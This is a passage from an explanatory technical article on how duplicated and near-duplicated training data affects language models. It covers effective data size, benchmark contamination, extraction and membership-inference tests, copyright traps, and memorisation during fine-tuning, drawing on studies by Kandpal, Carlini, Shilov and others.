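(σ²/n) × (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K).

For independent texts, the same quantity would be σ² divided by the number of texts. The collection is therefore worth

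n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

independent texts. Take a million texts with 100,000 meanings. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 500,000 independent texts, and if ρ is 0.9, only about 100,000. Adding more texts with the same meanings can never raise the number above K/ρ, which is about 111,000 when ρ is 0.9. A stronger model, with a higher ρ, thus gets less new information from the same collection.

The formula assumes that two texts either have the same meaning or have nothing in common. Real texts can fall between these extremes. The two flight advertisements, for example, share a purpose and most of their wording but state different facts. The formula also treats ρ as constant, although it changes during training.

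Meanings are not equally common either. Kazdan and colleagues allow for this by replacing K with one divided by the chance that two random texts share a meaning. But suppose 1% of a million documents are versions of one placeholder page, and the other 990,000 are all different. The chance that two random documents share a meaning is then about 1 in 10,000, so K becomes 10,000. With ρ at 0.9, the formula gives only 11,000 independent texts, although deleting the placeholder pages would leave 990,000. The repeated page dominates the average gradient, but the other documents still contain their information. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding why repetition matters more to stronger models than for deciding how much of a real corpus to delete.

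### Fine-tuning on rewritten test questions

Spiesberger and colleagues directly tested the effect of semantic duplicates. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, training the finished model further on a small dataset that contained duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark. They then tested the model on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote worked solutions for the training questions.

They used three benchmarks: murder mysteries from MuSR, logic puzzles from ZebraLogic and basic Python tasks from MBPP. Each MuSR mystery starts from a tree of facts, so the team could write a new story from the same tree, with or without changing facts that don't affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, reordered the clues or replaced categories such as colours with shapes. They also tested each model on a related control benchmark and fine-tuned some models on texts that had similar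 embeddings but were not duplicates. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Questions with duplicates | Questions without duplicates | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| | similar texts | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic | none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
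| | exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| | similar texts | – | 22.9 | not reported |
| MBPP | none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, including the half whose duplicates the model never saw, whether the duplicates were exact or semantic. The model can't have remembered the answers to that half, so it must have learned something about solving this kind of mystery. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the control score stayed flat. But the control for MuSR was so hard that the model scored close to chance, which would hide a modest improvement. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, so it is a weak test of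 logic.

Results on the other benchmarks are less clear. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than eight points. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's questions were already in Olmo 3's training data, so the model had already seen many of the questions treated as unseen. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the control score by almost 12 points, which looks like a real gain in programming, perhaps because the model had seen many new worked solutions.

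Texts that were merely similar gave no clear gain on any benchmark. This supports the claim that duplication matters more than a shared topic, but the MuSR comparison is weak because the closest texts in the corpus had a similarity of only about 0.4, and the team found nothing like a MuSR mystery among them. A better comparison would use new mysteries with different fact trees. The half of MuSR without duplicates comes close to this, and its questions gained as much from other mysteries as the duplicated half gained from its own.

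#### Duplicates at natural rates

The team then used more realistic amounts. From their search for MBPP duplicates, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. They applied this rate to MuSR by fine-tuning models on 10,000 ordinary examples, or on the same set with 500 of them replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 questions was:

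| Model | No duplicates | Exact duplicates | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 51.2% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 65.6% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 75.0% | 74.7% |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points in all three models. For Olmo 3, there was still no difference after five passes. Part of the later gap appeared because the accuracy of the model without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

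The rate is natural for one MBPP question, but less natural for the experiment as a whole. Duplicates of 125 questions made up 5% of the training examples. In a fine-tuning set of two million examples, that would be 100,000 murder mysteries, and the team found none in the data they searched. The result shows how much MuSR scores could rise if MuSR questions were as common in training data as simple programming tasks.

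### Duplicates shared by training and test sets

If some test items have near-duplicates in the training data, the test score mixes two abilities. Let s be the share of such items. The measured error rate is then

s × (error on items with duplicates) + (1 − s) × (error on new items).

An early example comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular collections of tiny photographs, each with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) used a neural network to find the most similar training image for each test image. One person then checked the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 pairs in a row that were not duplicates. About 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of the CIFAR-100 test images had duplicates, mostly in the training set but some within the test set. Most duplicates came from the same photograph, with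 changes such as shifted colours or a different crop.

On CIFAR-100, a standard model misclassified 26.1% of all test images but only 2.9% of those with a duplicate in the training set. The duplicated images made up 8.9% of the test set, so by the formula above, the model's error on the remaining images was about 28.3%. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, the overall error rose to 29.2%, probably in part because the new images were a little harder than the rest. Across six models, error rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 on CIFAR-10. The models kept the same ranking on CIFAR-100, and only two swapped places on CIFAR-10.

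The effect is sometimes smaller. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) removed near-duplicates from several image test sets after training and found that accuracy barely changed. The size of the effect depends on how many test items have duplicates and how much better the model does on those items. A model that already classifies nearly every new image correctly can't gain much from duplicates.

*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar comparison for language models, measuring loss on clean held-out text and on text that overlaps heavily with the training pool. In a model with 50 million parameters, loss was lower on the overlapping text than on the clean text by 0.129 after one pass through the pool and by 0.579 after 48 passes. A model that had never trained on the pool still had a gap of 0.074, so the overlapping text was slightly easier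 even without that training. Most of the gap after 48 passes came from training on related text.

Deduplicating the training set doesn't solve the problem of overlap with the test set. If the training data contains five paraphrases of a maths question in the test set, SemDeDup might delete four of them but keep the fifth, so the model still trains on a version of the test question. A training set can also have many internal duplicates and share nothing with the test set. Barz and Denzler did not search for duplicates within the training set because such duplicates change how much weight each example gets but don't reveal test answers.

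To find shared duplicates, developers have to compare every test item with the training data. If training hasn't started, they can delete the matching training examples. If it has, they can remove or replace the test items. When both sets come from one collection, they can deduplicate the whole collection before splitting it. These fixes only work for duplicates that the method detects. Spiesberger and colleagues applied published or standard ways of removing test questions from training data, five for CodeForces and seven for MBPP. Together, these caught only 10.87% of the confirmed duplicates for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP.

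## Tests of what models memorise

Researchers use extraction and membership inference to test what a model has memorised, because loss on new text and benchmark scores don't show whether it can reproduce somebody's email. In extraction, they try to get the model to output text it trained on. Membership inference is only an attempt to tell whether the model trained on a given text.

### Extraction

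The result of the prompted test described earlier depends heavily on how much of the training passage the model receives. Carlini and colleagues found that, in a sample weighted towards repeated text, a model with six billion parameters completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

Someone without the training data couldn't write such prompts, so this test is closer to a worst case than to everyday use. The alternative is to let the model generate text without a prompt and search the training data for matches. That measures what the model reproduces on its own, but it misses passages the model could complete if given the opening and almost never begins itself.

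Most extraction studies count only exact matches, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out. Carlini and colleagues looked at passages that occur thousands of times in the training data but that their largest model did not reproduce exactly. Many of the model's continuations differed from the original text only in unimportant characters, yet an exact-match test counts them as not memorised.

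Extraction tests can also overcount memorisation, because some continuations are easy to guess. The perfectly completed strings listed in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) include repeated "lorem ipsum" and a run of consecutive dates.

### Membership inference

The simplest test of whether a model trained on a text computes the model's loss on it and guesses that it did if the loss is low. This wrongly flags text that is easy to predict, so the ratio test divides the loss by another model's loss on the same text. If the tested model has a loss of 2.0 on a passage and the comparison model has 2.5, the ratio is 0.8, which suggests that the tested model trained on the passage. If both have a loss of 0.5 on a nursery rhyme, the ratio is 1, and the test won't flag the rhyme even if both models trained on it.

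Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the probability that a method rates a random training text as more likely to have been in the training data than a random outside text. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A high AUC doesn't mean that anyone could recover the text from the model. It can also be misleading if the two groups differ in some other way. If all the training texts are older than the outside texts, for example, the method may only be detecting their age. The cleanest design is to write new passages and add a random half of them to the training data.

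A membership test with a low average score can also detect some training passages with few false alarms. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) applied three membership tests to model-generated passages. For passages with only one copy in the training data, all three detection scores were close to chance. But with false alarms limited to 0.1% of new text, the best test still detected 10% of these passages, which is 100 times better than guessing, and up to 60% of heavily copied passages.

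About one in 1,000 of the 100-character spans the model generated was a copy, so even at 60%, a test with these error rates would wrongly flag five spans for every three copies it found.

### How recall rises with the number of copies

Kandpal and colleagues also counted how often models reproduced passages without a prompt. A passage with ten copies in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. If a single power law holds for all copy counts, the rate grows with the cube of the number of copies, so a passage with two copies would appear about eight times as often as a passage with one. Doubling the number of passes through the whole dataset raised the rate only about threefold.

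Carlini and colleagues found a rise that looks much slower. In their prompted test, each doubling of the number of copies added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of passages a model could complete. The two results are compatible because that share can't exceed 100%, while a passage the model can already complete may still appear more and more often in its output.

Both studies relied on repeats that occur naturally, so frequently copied text may also be easier to memorise for other reasons. In one family of models, Carlini and colleagues found that passages with 138 to 158 copies were memorised more often than those with 159 to 196, because many in the first group were mostly blank space. Training settings also affect memorisation. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that in one-billion-parameter models, larger batches increased verbatim recall most for sequences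 seen more than 32 times.

### Retraining without the copies

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of removal directly by training three 1.5-billion-parameter models: one on C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated 50-token passages. Each model then generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens that belonged to a 50-token run copied from the training data.

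| Training data | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Removing near-duplicates deleted only about 3% of the documents, but it cut copying tenfold after one training pass and sixfold after two. Copying rose in both deduplicated models between the first and second passes, possibly because the second pass repeats every remaining text. However, the team trained only one model of this size on each dataset.

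Kandpal et al. and Carlini et al. later tested some of the same models, so their results are further measurements of one experiment rather than independent replications.

| Test | Original C4 | Deduplicated C4 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct 400-character training passages in a million unprompted texts (Kandpal and colleagues) | 1,427,212 | 68,090 | 21-fold |
| Prompted passages completed, for those with fewer than 35 copies in C4 (Carlini and colleagues) | 3.6% | 1.2% | threefold |

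Both rows use the model trained without repeated 50-token passages. One likely reason the reduction is smaller in the prompted test is that an unprompted model has to begin a passage as well as continue it, and removing copies makes both less likely.

Deduplication didn't help in the prompted test for passages with more than about 100 copies in the original C4. Carlini and colleagues suspect the filters missed some of the duplicates. Lee and colleagues also found that their deduplicated models copied more when the prompt came from a passage that originally had duplicates.

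### How much a near-copy counts

Exact deduplication leaves near-copies in the data, and these affect what models memorise. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) studied copyright traps, invented passages that an author hides in a work to detect later whether a model was trained on it. Traps have to be repeated to be detectable, but a filter would delete exact repeats, so the team tried altered copies.

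They put ten versions of a 100-token passage into each of 100 books, always including the original, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model further on the books. Then they applied the ratio test to the originals:

| Versions in the training data | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Original and nine copies with 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| Original and nine copies with 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |
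| Original only | 0.59 |

Four evenly spaced changes are enough to get past a filter that looks for shared runs of 50 tokens.

The journal version, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), converts these scores into numbers of exact copies. The team trained more models on between one and ten exact copies and found the number, ν, that gave the same detection score as the altered set. The value of one altered copy is then

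ρ = (ν − 1) / (10 − 1).

In one run with 10 of the 100 tokens changed, ν was 6.36, so each altered copy was worth 5.36/9, or 0.60 of an exact one. The average results for GPT-Neo 1.3B were:

| Altered copy | Tokens shared with the original | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token changed | 99 | 0.90 |
| 5 tokens changed | 95 | 0.78 |
| 10 tokens changed | 90 | 0.65 |
| 25 tokens changed | 75 | 0.40 |
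| 50 tokens changed | 50 | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 73 | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 56 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 37 | 0.13 |

The value of the paraphrases was about what their shared wording alone would predict. GPT-4o's paraphrases kept 73 tokens on average and scored slightly lower than the copies with 75 tokens unchanged, even though the paraphrases preserved the meaning much better. In another test, replacing ten tokens with random ones instead of plausible ones distorted the meaning but lowered the value only from 0.65 to 0.54. Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends mostly on wording.

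The evidence supports that conclusion well for the models tested, which had at most a few billion parameters and received only brief further training. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch may memorise more by meaning. The gradient experiments by Kazdan and colleagues also suggest this, since stronger models responded more similarly to a text and its translation.

Verbatim recall was much weaker than detection in these experiments. With ten exact copies, the detection score for GPT-Neo 1.3B was 0.96. But when the team gave the model the first half of a passage, its continuation had an average edit similarity of only 0.21 to the real second half, compared with 0.12 after a single copy. When ten tokens were changed in the other nine copies, the similarity was 0.15. Near-copies therefore increased recall modestly, and the increase varied widely between passages.

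### Adding up near-copies

If the contributions add up, one exact copy and nine near-copies worth 0.8 each act like

1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 copies.

A filter for exact duplicates would count only one copy. The cubic relation from Kandpal and colleagues implies that a text with 8.2 copies would appear in unprompted output about 550 times as often as a text with one. This is a rough illustration, because it combines a value from membership inference with a rate from extraction. Adding up the near-copies is safe for nine, since ρ is an average over nine. It is not known whether 90 near-copies would act like 72 exact ones.

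To find out how common near-copies are, Shilov and colleagues searched part of SlimPajama, a large training dataset already deduplicated at the document level. They chose 100 passages with about 1,000 exact copies each and estimated that each passage also had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits. If each near-copy counts as at least 0.6 of an exact copy, these would be equivalent to at least 2,400 more exact copies. Typical passages have far fewer copies, but over 700,000 passages in the dataset occur at least 1,000 times.

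Uncounted near-copies may also account for some of the recall that studies that count natural repeats attribute to exact copies. Shilov and colleagues found in 2024 that almost 30% of repeated passages in the Pile had at least one near-copy with no more than four tokens changed. The Pile was the training data for most of the models that Carlini and colleagues tested.

### What semantic deduplication should do

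None of the language-model experiments above removed duplicates by embedding, so we can only infer how doing so affects memorisation. Suppose a 100-token text has ten near-copies, each with ten tokens changed, and ten loose paraphrases. If each near-copy counts as 0.65 of an exact copy and each paraphrase as 0.13, then together with the original they act like 8.8 copies. Deleting only the near-copies leaves the equivalent of 2.3 copies, while deleting only the paraphrases leaves 7.5. Removing close rewordings should therefore reduce verbatim recall a lot, and removing distant paraphrases as well should reduce it only a little further.

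Embeddings could help with near-copies that MinHash misses. If ten tokens scattered through a 100-token text are changed, the two versions share about 56 of 136 distinct five-token sequences. Their Jaccard index is 0.41, so MinHash with a cut-off of 0.8 keeps both. In the earlier toy model, their embedding similarity is 0.90, high enough for deletion at a threshold of 0.85 but not 0.95.

A lower MinHash threshold might catch the same near-copies without deleting paraphrases. Shilov and colleagues likewise suspect that stricter matching of wording could improve training efficiency more than matching meaning would. Someone concerned only with verbatim recall has little reason to choose a semantic threshold loose enough to catch distant paraphrases. Such a threshold would also delete more templated pages that contain different facts.

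### Direct tests in image generators

Researchers have tested embedding-based removal directly on image generators. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) compares two small models of the same design, one trained after removing only exact duplicates and the other after also removing near-duplicates with SSCD, an embedding model for detecting copied images. The researchers took the 350,000 most-duplicated training examples and generated 500 images from each caption. They counted an example as potentially memorised if many of the images generated from its caption were nearly identical. Removing near-duplicates cut the number of such examples about fivefold.

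This is good evidence that embeddings can find the duplicates that cause copying, at least among images. The test covered the most-duplicated examples, where removing duplicates can help most, so the reduction in copying across the whole dataset could be different.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a smaller effect. An image generator retrained on a deduplicated version of CIFAR-10 reproduced 986 training images, compared with 1,280 before deduplication, a drop of 23%. The researchers expected deduplication to help more with large web datasets, where they had seen a much stronger link between duplication and copying. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* also attributes the copying of training images to their duplication in the dataset.

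*Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) tested the effect of repeating training images with either the same caption or a different one each time. Models copied more when the caption was also the same, presumably because it worked as a consistent cue. SemDeDup compares only the images, so it would treat both kinds of repeat alike.

*HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) used this method on an image generator's training data, partly to reduce the risk of memorisation. It grouped the images' SSCD embeddings into 16,000 clusters and removed about 20% of the images.

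### Repeated fragments in different documents

Many repeated passages appear in otherwise unrelated documents. For example, two different programs may begin with the same software licence. If two 2,000-token documents share only a 100-token passage, their toy similarity is 0.05. No sensible threshold is that low, so semantic deduplication of whole documents keeps every copy of the passage.

Removing repeated runs of 50 tokens removes exact fragments but misses many altered ones. Shilov and colleagues estimate that, for each of their chosen passages, about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits would remain in SlimPajama. Each near-copy has more than 0.3 times the effect of an exact copy on memorisation, so if their effects add up, together they would have the effect of at least 750 exact copies.

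A stricter filter, such as one that removes repeated runs of 20 tokens, would catch more repeated text but would also remove more passages from useful documents. Lee and colleagues warn that removing repeated passages could delete a text's attribution while leaving the text.

### Is repetition necessary?

Kandpal and colleagues found that models very rarely reproduce passages that occur only once. But other researchers report that models do memorise rare text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "recitation" of frequent sequences from "recollection" of rare ones, and tracks both through the training of the Pythia models.

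Forgetting seems to explain the difference. Training on other data tended to push the model away from the recited sequences, so repeated exposure probably helped the model retain them. That push was weaker for the recollected sequences, which may be why a few exposures were enough.

Memorisation also depends on the text itself. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) uses a measure of how complex a sequence is for the model. Models were more likely to memorise simpler sequences after few exposures, and usually needed repetition to memorise complex ones. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues found that the infrequent passages their largest model had memorised tended to be easy to complete.

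These findings are compatible. Models retain little of most passages that occur once, but they memorise a few easily, and extra copies greatly raise the chance that they memorise the rest. Some "rare" passages may also have near-copies that a count of exact matches misses. Deduplication should therefore make memorisation much less common, but it can't guarantee that a model won't reproduce a particular phone number.

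### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data is often private, and a model may memorise it after a single pass. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models for one pass on a million sequences of 128 tokens. They prompted each model with the first 50 tokens of a sequence and checked whether it reproduced the next 50, leaving out sequences that the model could reproduce before fine-tuning. Pythia 1.4B memorised 0.015% of the sequences from FineWeb and 4.59% of those from Enron, a collection of company emails.

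A single pass over the fine-tuning data could still expose a model to the same sequence several times, because the data contained duplicates. Borkar and colleagues removed duplicates only from the data for a separate classifier that predicts memorisation. To see what drives memorisation, they compared memorised sequences with others that were about equally easy for the original model to learn. They counted how often the eight-token runs in each sequence's ending occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. For one group of maths texts, the median count was about 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for the others. Parts of a sequence may therefore have many copies even when the whole sequence looks unique.

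Earlier training data also matters. The sequences that Pythia predicted best before fine-tuning shared far more eight-token runs with its original training data than the rest did. Deduplicating the fine-tuning set can't undo that earlier exposure.

The classifier uses measurements from the model before fine-tuning, such as its loss on a sequence and how far that loss falls after one training step. It learns from the results of one fine-tuning run and then predicts what later runs will memorise. For Pythia, the classifier's detection scores ranged from 0.900 to 0.999 across six datasets.

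Borkar and colleagues then removed the 10% of sequences with the highest predicted risk and fine-tuned another model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, on the rest. The table shows the share of sequences it memorised.

| Fine-tuning data | Nothing removed | Random 10% removed | Riskiest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack (code) | 3.72% | 3.65% | 1.87% |
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 4.87% | 4.54% | 2.90% |
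| OpenWebMath (maths) | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0% |

Removing the riskiest sequences raised perplexity on new text of the same kind by at most 1.6%. It nearly eliminated memorisation of maths and web pages, but left more than half of it for conversations. The classifier was worse at separating memorised conversations from the rest, so developers would have to inspect a much larger share of them. When the team left duplicates in the classifier's data, the number of copies and the compressibility of the text alone predicted memorisation of conversations with a score of about 0.95. For chat data, removing duplicates and near-copies first may therefore be more effective.
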